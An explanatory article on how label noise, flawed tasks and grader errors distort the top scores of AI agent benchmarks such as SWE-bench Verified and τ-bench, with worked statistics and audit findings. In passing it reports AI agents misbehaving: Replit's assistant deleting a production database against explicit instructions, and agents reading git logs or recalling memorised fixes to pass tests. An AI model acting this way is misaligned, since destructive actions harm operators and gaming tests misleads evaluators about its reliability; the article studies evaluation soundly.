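# How label noise and score ceilings in agent benchmarks obscure the last few percent of AI agent reliability

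## What does an agent benchmark measure, and why do its last few points matter?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a terminal, a browser or a customer database, over several steps and reads the result of each step before choosing the next. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing agents. The main score is usually the share of tasks the agent completed. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and companies rely on them to decide what work to give an agent and how closely to monitor it.

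By 2026, benchmark scores had climbed close to the top of the scale. R&D World (2026) collected June scores for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model: 95.5 percent on SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs), 88.0 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) and 85.0 percent on OSWorld-Verified (desktop software). The SWE-bench Verified score means the model failed roughly 22 tasks. What those failures show about its reliability depends on whether they came from the model's mistakes or from mistakes by the people who wrote the test.

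### The parts of a task

A task is one benchmark item. It consists of an instruction, an environment for the agent to work in, and a grader, which is the tests, script or model that decides whether a run passes. Harbor is a framework for running agent tests, and its *Task Structure* documentation describes a task as a folder containing an instruction file, a test script for grading and, typically, a file that defines a container, the isolated computing environment in which the agent works. The folder can also include a script with the reference solution, which is the task author's own way of doing the job and is usually called the gold patch in coding benchmarks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a reference solution for every task, because a known answer that passes the grader shows that the task is solvable and that the grader works.

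The harness is the software that runs the agent on the task, gives it tools and records the result. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the run as a loop. The model writes some text, usually including a tool call, and the harness executes the call and returns the output or an error message. This repeats, for a handful of calls or for thousands, until the agent declares itself finished or hits a limit on steps, time or cost. Then the grader examines what the agent left behind. In Harbor's format, the test script typically writes a 1 or a 0 to a file, and only that number counts toward the score.

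An agent benchmark score measures a model together with its harness. In internal experiments on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Anthropic found that scores differed by 6 percentage points between the setups with the most and the least computing resources.

### One run, followed to its verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) prints several runs in full, and one shows how a mostly competent run can score zero. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, works for an online shop. A second language model plays the customer, Yusuf Rossi, who wants to exchange the keyboard in a delivered order for one with clicky switches, and the thermostat in the same order for one that works with Google Home. The agent's prompt includes the shop's policy, which allows only one exchange call per order and requires the agent to gather the full list of items before making it.

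Rossi opens by mentioning "a couple of exchanges". The agent confirms his identity by name and zip code and asks for details, but he describes only the keyboard. The agent looks up the order and the catalogue, finds no exact match in stock and offers two alternatives. Rossi agrees, and the agent calls the exchange tool, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When Rossi brings up the thermostat, the agent finds the right model, gets his approval and calls the tool again. The tool returns an error because it accepts only delivered orders. The agent passes the case to a human colleague, with a note that wrongly gives the status as still "delivered".

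The reference actions exchange both items in a single call, and the grader compares the database they produce with the agent's final database. The two databases differ only in the thermostat, but the run scores 0, the same as if the agent had ignored the customer. Kirgis and colleagues object to this loss of information. A coding agent that fails because of a minor syntax error gets the same score as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code.

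This looks like a real failure, since the agent had been given the rule. Yao and colleagues concede that the simulated customer approved the first exchange without knowing about the rule, but they reply that real customers do not know shop policies either, and that handling this is the agent's job.

### How four benchmarks decide success

**SWE-bench** (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks drawn from bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the report and the project's code, and produces a patch (a set of edits). The grader applies the patch and runs tests that the agent did not receive. Some of these tests failed before the developers' own fix and must now pass, while the rest already passed and must still pass. A patch that fails any test counts as a failure, even if it partly fixes the problem, as *Characterizing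 the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains. OpenAI curated a 500-task subset called SWE-bench Verified, but even its tests may not cover everything a patch can affect, according to *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025).

**τ-bench** tests agents on customer service and originally had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. An agent passes a task only if the final database is identical to the target and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, such as a refund amount. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that many sequences of actions count as correct if they lead to the target state. The newest version, Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, adds a banking domain, where success still depends on making the right updates to the simulated database.

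**Terminal-Bench** tests agents on command-line work. It launched with 80 tasks, and version 2.0 has 89. The tasks involve compiling code, training models, configuring systems and debugging, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The agent works inside a container, and a test script then runs in the same container. The agent passes a task only if every test in the script succeeds, according to *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Inspect Evals' guide to running the benchmark. Leaderboard scores are averaged over five repetitions.

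**OSWorld** (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 369 tasks on an Ubuntu desktop computer. The agent sees the screen through screenshots or a text description, and controls the machine by mouse and keyboard. Each task has its own evaluation script, which collects evidence from the machine after the run. If the task is to delete Amazon's cookies, the script reads the browser's cookie data and checks that they are gone. The grader can give partial credit, and it rewards an agent for correctly declaring an infeasible task infeasible.

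All four graders check a stand-in for whether the job was done properly, so their verdicts can be wrong. A false pass is an incorrect or incomplete result that the grader marks as a success. Yao and colleagues describe a possible case in their own benchmark, in which an agent returns an item without the customer's explicit consent. This breaks the policy but still leaves the database in the correct state. A false fail is a correct result that the grader marks as a failure. A flawed task is one whose instruction, environment, answer key or grader is wrong or ambiguous enough to make the verdict untrustworthy. Label noise means all the errors in a benchmark's verdicts, whatever their cause.

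### Pass rate, pass@k and pass^k

Language models vary from run to run, so an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. The pass rate is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks. Two further measures describe what happens when the agent repeats the same task k times:

- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds.
- **pass^k** is the probability that all k succeed.

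If an agent succeeds on a given task with probability p, then pass@k for that task is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. The benchmark's score on either metric is the average over tasks. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75 percent success rate has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42 percent. The first formula gives the same agent a pass@3 of about 98 percent. Evaluators do not know p, so they run each task n times, count c successes and estimate pass^k as C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. This is the fraction of all groups of k runs in which every run passed.

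Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because agents with the same pass rate can differ in how consistently they pass each task. On a ten-task benchmark, for example, an agent that passes nine tasks every time and always fails the tenth has the same 90% pass rate as one that passes each task nine times out of ten.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| pass@8 | 90% | over 99.99% |
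| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |

An operator can learn which tasks agent A can't do and send them elsewhere, but agent B may fail on any task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures this difference with an outcome-consistency score, which is (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks, where p is the agent's probability of passing a given task. The score is 0 if the agent passes each task half the time, and 1 if its result on each task is always the same. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.64.

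Real agents fall in between. In the 2024 tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o had a pass rate of about 61 percent on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25 percent. If it had had the same 61 percent chance of passing every task, its pass^8 would have been only about 2 percent. So GPT-4o must have passed a fair number of tasks reliably and the others only sometimes or almost never. Models may also rank differently on the two measures. Sierra reports that on the banking tasks, some lower-scoring models are much more consistent across repeated trials.

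### What the last points are worth

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 jobs a day and nobody checks the results. At a success rate of 95 percent, 50 jobs fail each day. At 99 percent, 10 fail, and at 99.9 percent, 1 fails. Going from 95 to 99 percent removes four fifths of the failures, while going from 60 to 64 percent removes only a tenth, even though the two steps look the same size on a chart. Last-mile reliability is an agent's success rate in this upper range, where it already succeeds on nearly everything.

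Differences in reliability grow when jobs are chained together. If a piece of work consists of 20 jobs that must all succeed, and failures are independent, a 95 percent success rate per job means the work succeeds 36 percent of the time. At 99 percent per job it succeeds 82 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent per job, 98 percent of the time.

Someone also has to find the failures. If 50 of 1,000 results are bad and nothing shows which ones, that person has to check them all, and much of the saving is lost. How many failures are tolerable depends on their consequences. Rabanser and colleagues point to aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and to Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought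 only small improvements in reliability.

A benchmark score does not convert directly into a failure count at work. Benchmarks often use tasks chosen because they are hard, and everyday jobs may be easier, or messier in ways that no test includes. Most suites were also originally built for a purpose other than measuring reliability. Anthropic distinguishes capability tests, which measure what an agent can do and should start at a low pass rate, from regression tests, which should stay near 100 percent and reveal when something breaks. A capability test can become a regression test as agents improve. Once that happens, errors in the test that were tolerable when agents failed half the tasks affect the last few points, which are the only part of the scale people still look at.

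### Two readings of a plateau

When one new agent after another lands within a point of the last, somewhere in the nineties, there are two ways to explain it.

On one reading, the failures are real and form a long tail of many rare, varied kinds that persist while average performance rises. Rossi's thermostat is an example. That failure required a particular rule, a customer who raised his requests one at a time, and an agent that asked what else he wanted only after it had used up the one exchange. Training that fixes this case may not help with the next unusual combination. If this reading is right, the plateau is a warning, and people should keep checking the agent's work.

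The other reading of a plateau is that the agent is still improving but the benchmark has no valid tasks left to show it. Every benchmark with flawed tasks has a ceiling, the score that a perfect agent would get with the flaws left in. As agents approach the ceiling, their scores bunch together until the benchmark is saturated, meaning the top scores can no longer be told apart statistically. Anthropic warns that large improvements in capability then show up as small increases in score. In that case the plateau is weak evidence about the agent, and an operator who thinks the agent has stopped improving will supervise it too much.

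As agents improve, flaws in the test can account for a growing share of their failures. In 2024, Yao and colleagues examined 40 failed runs of GPT-4o, one for each task it failed out of 115. They attributed 36 to the agent and 4 to typos or ambiguities in the customer's instructions, which they then fixed. If those flaws had remained, an agent that corrected all 36 of its own mistakes would have scored about 96.5 percent, barring lucky guesses, and all its remaining failures would have come from those four tasks. Such flaws can also be more common. On the airline tasks, average pass^5 roughly doubled when Kirgis and colleagues removed the flawed tasks.

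The score alone does not show which interpretation is correct. An all-fail task, one that no tested agent has passed, may be very hard or broken. Contamination, the exposure of a model to a benchmark's tasks or solutions during training, makes scores even harder to interpret, because a model that has memorized the expected answer can pass even a task whose instruction does not determine that answer.

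Both readings can be true of the same benchmark. Of 25 failures on a 500-task suite, 15 might come from faults in the test and 10 from the agent. The published score would be 95 percent whatever the split, so someone planning those 1,000 daily jobs would not know whether to prepare for 50 failures or about 20, even if the jobs resembled the benchmark exactly.

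## How do flawed tasks distort a score near the top?

A recorded score depends on the agent's true success rate, p, and on the grader's false-fail and false-pass rates. The false-fail rate, α, is the share of correct results that the grader rejects, and the false-pass rate, β, is the share of incorrect results that it accepts.

A run can earn a pass in two ways. Either the agent does the job and the grader accepts it, with probability p(1 − α), or the agent gets it wrong and the grader misses the mistake, with probability (1 − p)β. The recorded score q is the sum:

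q = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β

A perfect agent has p = 1 and scores 1 − α, which is the ceiling. If 5 percent of the tasks are unpassable and the grader is otherwise perfect, α is 5 percent and the ceiling is 95. An agent that gets everything wrong scores β, so the full range of ability has to fit between β and 1 − α. Solving for p gives the true success rate:

p = (q − β) / (1 − α − β)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to HIV tests of 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3 percent. Correcting for the test's known errors lowers the estimate to 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data can't exclude a rate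 of zero. Infections were about as rare as the test's mistakes. The same problem appears near the top of a benchmark, where the agent's failures are rare.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to AI outputs graded by a language model. They show that grading errors raise the scores of weak systems and lower those of strong ones. The errors cancel out when the true success rate is p = β/(α + β), where α is the share of correct outputs marked wrong and β is the share of wrong outputs marked correct. If α is 5 percent and β is 2 percent, that point is about 29 percent. An agent with a true success rate above 90 percent is far above it, so its measured score is too low.

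### How many recorded failures are real?

Suppose an agent with a true success rate of 99 percent does 10,000 runs on a benchmark with α = 5 percent and β = 2 percent. The agent succeeds 9,900 times, but the grader wrongly rejects 495 of those results. It also correctly rejects 98 of the 100 bad results. The benchmark therefore records 593 failures and a score of 94.1 percent, but only 98 of those failures, about one in six, are real.

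The same benchmark gives a much more accurate picture of a weaker agent:

| True success rate | Recorded score | Share of recorded failures that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.8% | 93% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 69% |
| 95% | 90.4% | 51% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 17% |
| 99.9% | 94.9% | 2% |

The last column, (1 − p)(1 − β) / (1 − q), corresponds to what *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* calls a predictive value, the chance that a test result is right. Once agents' true failure rate drops below roughly α, the grader makes more mistakes than the agents do.

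For this reason, the share of wrong verdicts that an audit finds applies only to agents of about the same strength as those audited. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that 15.3 percent of fail verdicts across five benchmarks were wrong. If the agents had failed half their runs, α would be about 13 percent. For an agent with a true success rate of 99 percent on the same tasks, more than 90 percent of the fail verdicts would then be wrong.

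### Correcting a score when the error rate is uncertain

Near the top, a small error in the α used for the correction greatly changes the estimated failure rate. Suppose an agent scores 94 percent on a benchmark with no false passes, and auditors know only that α is between 4 and 6 percent. The true success rate is 97.9 percent (0.94/0.96) if α is 4 percent, 98.9 percent if it is 5 percent, and 100 percent if it is 6 percent. The true failure rate could therefore be anything from 0 to about 2 percent. At a score of 60 percent, the same uncertainty would move the corrected success rate only between 62.5 and 63.8 percent.

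Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page mentions an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 percent of that benchmark's tasks contain errors. If all of those errors caused false fails, then at a score of 94 percent, any α above 6 percent would imply a success rate over 100 percent. An α of 10 percent, for example, would imply 104 percent. Edwards and colleagues treat impossible values like this as a warning that the assumed error rates either are wrong or come from a population unlike the one under study.

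Using the share of flawed tasks as α is a common mistake, because some flaws make a task easier to pass, and an agent can get past others by guessing what the tests check for. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding suite, are broken. If none of them could be passed, the ceiling would be about 70 percent, but the top score had already reached 80.3 percent.

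METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured a ceiling directly while studying how many AI-written patches the maintainers of open-source projects would accept. Because maintainers disagree with each other, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by that figure, so a raw 34 percent became 50 percent. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction with α = 32 percent and β = 0, and it assumes that maintainers would reject good work from an agent as often as from a person.

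### How a floor imitates a long tail

Unpassable tasks put a floor under the recorded failure rate. Suppose 5 percent of a benchmark's tasks are unpassable, the grader is otherwise perfect, and each new model fails half as often as the last:

| Model | True failure rate | Recorded failure rate | Drop from previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% | |
| 2 | 10% | 14.5% | 40% |
| 3 | 5% | 9.8% | 33% |
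| 4 | 2.5% | 7.4% | 24% |
| 5 | 1.25% | 6.2% | 16% |

Progress is perfectly steady, but the recorded figures seem to show it running out.

A real long tail of hard tasks can produce the same numbers. Suppose the benchmark has no flawed tasks, but 5 percent of its tasks are too hard for all five models, and failures on the other 95 percent halve from one model to the next as before. The recorded failure rates would be identical to those in the table. Testing a sixth model wouldn't help, because its expected failure rate is 5.6 percent under both explanations. Only inspecting the tasks can show which explanation is right.

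Subtracting the floor, α, recovers the steady halving only if the analyst has the right value for it, and an error of one point is enough to create a false trend. If the analyst subtracts 4 percent instead of 5, the successive drops are 48, 45, 41 and 35 percent, and progress still seems to be slowing. With 6 percent, the drops are 53, 56, 63 and 86 percent, and progress seems to be speeding up.

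The floor also limits which reliability levels a benchmark can test. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to METR (2026), a 99 percent horizon cannot yet be measured because that would require label noise far below 1 percent and about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths. If flawed tasks stopped every model at 98 percent, every model's estimated 99 percent horizon would be zero, however good the models were.

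Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) observe in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that scores on older language model tests also often level off at 90 to 95 percent, after which developers blame label noise for the remaining errors and move on to a harder test. They rechecked samples from fifteen such tests, mostly short questions rather than agent tasks. On most of the fifteen, label noise accounted for more than half of the models' failures, but the rest included real failures.

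### How false passes and contamination hide real failures

False passes distort the score in the opposite direction. Their rate, β, is an average over the bad results an agent actually produces, so it can rise as agents improve. If β stayed at 2 percent for every kind of mistake, the benchmark would miss only one real failure in fifty, which would hardly matter. But a strong agent no longer makes crude mistakes, such as writing code that won't run. Its remaining mistakes are subtle, such as failing to handle a special case, and a test script is more likely to miss them.

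*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic graders, describes an experiment in which the grader was a language model working without reference answers. As the model producing the answers got stronger, the share of wrong answers that the grader caught fell from 68 to 17 percent. Suppose an agent's true failure rate falls from 10 to 5 percent while its grader weakens by that much. If the grader never fails a correct answer, the recorded failure rate drops from 6.8 to about 0.85 percent, so a halving looks like an eightfold improvement. Most agent benchmarks use graders that have reference answers, and Gupta and Joshi regard the same decline in those graders as a hypothesis.

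Audits of false passes usually report the share of passes that are wrong, which is smaller than β for a strong agent. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) report in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that strengthened tests reject 17.7 percent of the median leading agent's passing patches on SWE-bench Verified. If such an agent scores 78 percent, about 14 of every 100 tasks are false passes. With the 22 recorded failures, that makes 36 bad results, of which the original tests missed 14, so β is about 39 percent. This assumes that the stronger tests are right and that there are no false fails.

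How much bad work passes also depends on what counts as success. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, even after the study adjusted for disagreement among them. Some objections were about style, and the agents had no chance to revise their work as a human contributor would. Other objections were about code that didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

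If a grader catches no defects, no correction can help. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines language-model judges that monitor customer transactions handled by AI agents. In one batch, the judge flagged no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. The Rogan–Gladen formula estimates a defect rate of zero or less here, because there are no flagged defects to scale up.

Contamination can hide real failures even when the grader works as intended. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that reviewers had judged almost impossible to solve as written. One required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the instruction didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the release notes of Django, the software it was repairing.

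A model that has memorized such answers can score above the ceiling. Suppose 6 percent of tasks are impossible to pass without inside knowledge, and a model has memorized the answers to half of them but fails 3 percent of the valid tasks. It scores 0.94 × 0.97 + 0.03, or 94.2 percent. An analyst who knows about the flawed tasks but not the memorization divides by 0.94 and gets slightly more than 100 percent, which hides the model's 3 percent failure rate on valid tasks.

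### What repeated runs can separate

Running every task several times may seem like a way to tell the agent's failures from the test's. It does distinguish failures that always hit the same tasks from failures that come and go. Both the agent and the test can produce either kind, though. The table assumes that everything not mentioned works perfectly:

| What goes wrong | Pass rate | pass@8 | pass^8 |
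|---|---|---|---|
| The agent always fails 2% of tasks | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 2% of tasks are unpassable | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| The agent fails any task 2% of the time | 98% | over 99.99% | 85% |
| The grader rejects 2% of correct runs at random | 98% | over 99.99% | 85% |

The first two rows match for every k because pass^k can't exceed 1 − b when a share b of tasks always fails, whether those tasks are unpassable or the agent just always fails them. The last two rows match because a 2 percent error rate per run gives 0.98⁸, or about 0.85, whether the agent or the grader makes the mistake. A perfect agent can therefore look unreliable. With a grader that wrongly fails 2 percent of runs, its pass^20 would be only 67 percent.

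Rabanser and colleagues' outcome-consistency score has the same limitation. A task that no agent can pass gets the full score of 1 because its result never changes. A grader that randomly rejects 2 percent of correct runs lowers a perfect agent's score to 0.92.

Repeated runs put an upper limit on the share of tasks that could be impossible to pass. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each model 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Kimi-K3 passed 93.9 percent of the tasks at least once, so at most about 6 percent can be impossible, unless some passes were false. It passed only 17.6 percent in all 20 runs (its pass^20 score), so many of its failures were intermittent. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Across five repeats, one model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 of them every time.

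When no agent passes a task, running it again does little to show whether the task is flawed. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines an archive of 639 scored task submissions, 125 of which no agent had passed honestly, and concludes that pass rates can't show whether the agent or the task was at fault. Repeated runs can still help people choose which tasks to check. While building τ-bench, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task more than 40 times and checked those with zero or low success rates.

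A flawed task can also cause intermittent failures, even when the grader is perfectly consistent. Suppose a coding task has two valid solutions and the tests accept only one. An agent that chooses between them at random passes half the time and appears unreliable, though all its work is correct. If 10 percent of tasks had this flaw, a perfect agent would have a pass rate of 95 percent and a pass^8 of about 90 percent.

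Grader errors may cluster by task instead of occurring at random across runs. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) measured this in about 25,000 groups, each with eight answers to one math problem, all from one small model. Errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight graded answers carried about as much information about the error rate as 1.7 independent ones. Some of the clustering may reflect harder problems. If an agent benchmark had the same correlation and a 2 percent false-fail rate, a perfect agent's pass^8 would be about 95 percent under a standard statistical model (the beta-binomial), compared with 85 percent if errors were random and 98 percent if they were fixed to particular tasks.

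False passes can be just as persistent. According to *Veritas* (2026), the grader for τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, gives full marks on 23 tasks to an agent that does nothing. That agent would have a pass^k of 100 percent on those tasks for any k.

### When error rates differ between tasks and agents

The formula assumes that α and β are the same for every task and every agent. Suppose 5 percent of tasks are unpassable and the agent really fails 5 percent of tasks. If its failures are spread independently of the flaws, it scores 90.25 percent, and dividing by 0.95 gives the correct 95 percent. But if it fails exactly the flawed tasks, it scores 95 percent, because a task can only fail once, and the correction then makes the agent look perfect. In general, when the rates vary by task, the recorded score is

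q = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)β − Cov(p, α + β)

where p, α and β outside the last term are averages over tasks. The covariance is negative when the agent does worse on tasks with unreliable graders, and the simple formula then overestimates its true success rate.

Difficult tasks may well have less reliable graders. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader rejected 0.6 percent of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49 percent of correct answers to the hardest quarter. If a weak model solved only the easiest quarter, the grader would seem to produce almost no false fails. But it would reject at least 12 percent of a perfect model's answers, even if it made no mistakes on the middle half. So a false-fail rate measured on older agents can be much too low for current agents, which are solving the hard problems where correct work gets rejected.

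Differences in false-fail rates between agents can reverse their ranking. For example, agent X succeeds 98 percent of the time, and the grader wrongly rejects 4 percent of its correct work. Agent Y succeeds 99 percent of the time but more often chooses valid solutions that the tests weren't written to accept, so its false-fail rate is 6 percent. With no false passes, X scores 94.1 percent and Y 93.1 percent. Correcting both scores with the average α of 5 percent gives X a failure rate of about 1 percent and Y about 2 percent, when the true rates are 2 percent for X and 1 percent for Y.

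Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. A language model graded two other models' answers to exam questions, and correcting the scores with the same grader error rates for both models ranked the less accurate one higher, with high confidence. Fiedler shows that the bias from a shared correction grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α − β), so it is worst with poor graders. Dong and colleagues tested the passing patches of 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found that stronger tests rejected from 10.8 to 23.2 percent of them, depending on the agent. Chance would not explain that much variation. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of a difficult exam for language models, notes that flawed questions concentrated in one subject can favor some model families over others.

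Using separate error rates for each agent would fix this, but measuring them usually requires people to check a sample of results, and those people make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that the same formula applies to their verdicts. If reviewers wrongly rejected 1 percent of correct results, an agent that actually fails 1 percent of the time would appear to fail about 2 percent of the time.

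## What did audits of the main coding benchmarks find?

Developers of open-source projects write tests to check their own fixes. SWE-bench uses those tests to grade agents that have never seen the fixes. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly measured how often the tests grade agents' work incorrectly, first in SWE-bench and then in the two suites that followed it, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

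### The original 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench almost automatically. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that were merged into the project's code, resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. Then they ran the tests with and without each fix, and dropped any pull request that didn't make at least one failing test pass.

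These steps guarantee that the developers' own fix passes, but they don't show whether someone who has read only the issue could write a patch that passes. Tests written after the fix can depend on function names, error messages or side effects that appear nowhere in the issue. Jimenez and colleagues considered models' freedom to solve tasks in their own way a strength of the benchmark, but some tests accept only the developers' approach.

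The flawed tasks made little difference to scores in 2023. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96 percent of the benchmark's tasks, so it would have failed nearly all of the flawed ones even if they had been fixed.

### The 2024 filtering

By August 2024 the best agents solved 20 percent of SWE-bench, and some of the remaining tasks looked impossible. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes one from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reports that a function ignores its `copy` argument and asks whether they are missing something. An agent might reasonably make the argument work, but the developers decided to retire it. Their test checks for a deprecation warning with the exact wording they chose in a discussion the agent can't read.

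OpenAI worked with 93 software developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three rated it 2 or 3 on either question or flagged another major problem. Under this rule, 38.3 percent of the tasks had underspecified issues, 61.1 percent had unfair tests, and 68.3 percent were removed in all. OpenAI chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remaining 540 or so, keeping as many of the hardest as it could.

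GPT-4o scored 33.2 percent on the new set, up from 16 percent on the original with the same harness. Part of the rise could have come from easier tasks, so OpenAI compared scores within groups of tasks that developers had judged equally difficult. Scores rose within these groups too, most clearly among the easier tasks, which suggests that the filter had removed impossible tasks as well as hard ones.

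Many of the removed tasks were still passable. If GPT-4o had failed all of them, its 33.2 percent on the surviving 31.7 percent of tasks would have given it 10.5 percent on the original benchmark. It scored 16 percent, so it must have passed roughly 8 percent of the removed tasks, assuming that the 500 tasks are typical of the survivors. OpenAI said the filter was probably overzealous. Removing a task after one objection out of three discards many sound tasks, but it should let few flawed ones through.

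### The February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

Many flawed tasks did get through. By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. Its staff picked out the 138 tasks that o3, a reasoning model from 2025, didn't solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

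The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks:

| Finding | Share of audited tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce details of the solution that the issue doesn't specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features that the issue doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious flaw found | 40.6% | 56 |

The task pylint-4551 shows how a test can enforce a detail that is missing from the issue, in this case a function's name. Pylint checks Python code and comes with a program, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of the code's structure. The task is to make pyreverse read type hints, so that a parameter declared as text appears as text in the diagram. The developers' fix added a helper function, `get_annotation`, and their new test file imports it by name. If an agent puts the same logic in a function with a different name, Python stops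 with an import error while loading the test file, and the agent fails even if its diagrams are correct.

In sympy-18199, the tests cover more work than the issue describes. SymPy is a library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds the values of x for which xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. According to the issue, the function misses the solution x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. For example, 0⁵ and 17² both leave a remainder of 0 when divided by 17. The developers' pull request fixed this issue and two others, and one of its changes made the function work when p isn't prime. The tests cover all three issues, though the task description includes only the first. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

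The 138 tasks are a selected group, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The engineers found 82 flawed tasks, or 16.4 percent of the 500, and there may be more among the 362 they didn't review. Even 16.4 percent is well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

In a small check, METR showed maintainers 31 AI patches that had failed the SWE-bench tests, covering 27 tasks. It found only one task where the tests had rejected a patch that deserved to be merged, which seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. But with a sample this small, the true share of such tasks could be as high as about 19 percent (the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval). The two teams also measured different things. OpenAI's engineers looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing and counted those whose tests could reject correct work. METR counted correct patches among the failures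 of older models, which still made many mistakes of their own, so a patch could be wrong even if the task's tests were flawed.

### Scores above the ceiling

If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks, a perfect agent would pass the other 418 and score 83.6 percent. Undiscovered flaws in the unaudited tasks would hardly lower that ceiling, because o3 passed those tasks consistently. In February 2026 the best score was less than three percentage points below the ceiling, so the benchmark seemed to leave little room for higher scores.

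Within two months, a model had scored ten points above the supposed ceiling. Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports 93.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models reports 95 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 95.5 percent for Claude Mythos 5. Each score is an average over five trials.

Mythos 5's score means it passed between 477 and 478 tasks per trial on average. Even if it passed all 418 tasks without a known flaw, it must also have passed about 60 of the 82 flawed ones. Weaker agents had passed some of them too. Dong and colleagues report that the top ten agents on the official leaderboard together solve 91 percent of the tasks. None of the ten passed the other 45 or so, so together they passed at least 37 of the flawed tasks.

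OpenAI had described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, but most were evidently solvable. The 83.6 percent is best read as the score a perfect agent would get if it could not find out what the tests require.

Mythos 5's remaining failures, 22 or 23 per trial, could be on flawed tasks or on the 418 tasks without known flaws. Even before considering false passes, the published score is therefore compatible with a success rate on those 418 tasks of anywhere from about 95 percent, if all the failures were on them, to 100 percent, if none were.

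### How models get the missing information

An agent can sometimes guess from the surrounding code what the developers would have called a new function, and OpenAI concedes that some models might come up with `get_annotation` unprompted. In the SymPy task, an agent that decided to improve the whole function might pass the extra tests without knowing about them.

Agents may also look up the answer. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents read later versions of the code in git logs, which record a project's changes. An agent that finds the developers' fix there can copy its function names as well as its logic.

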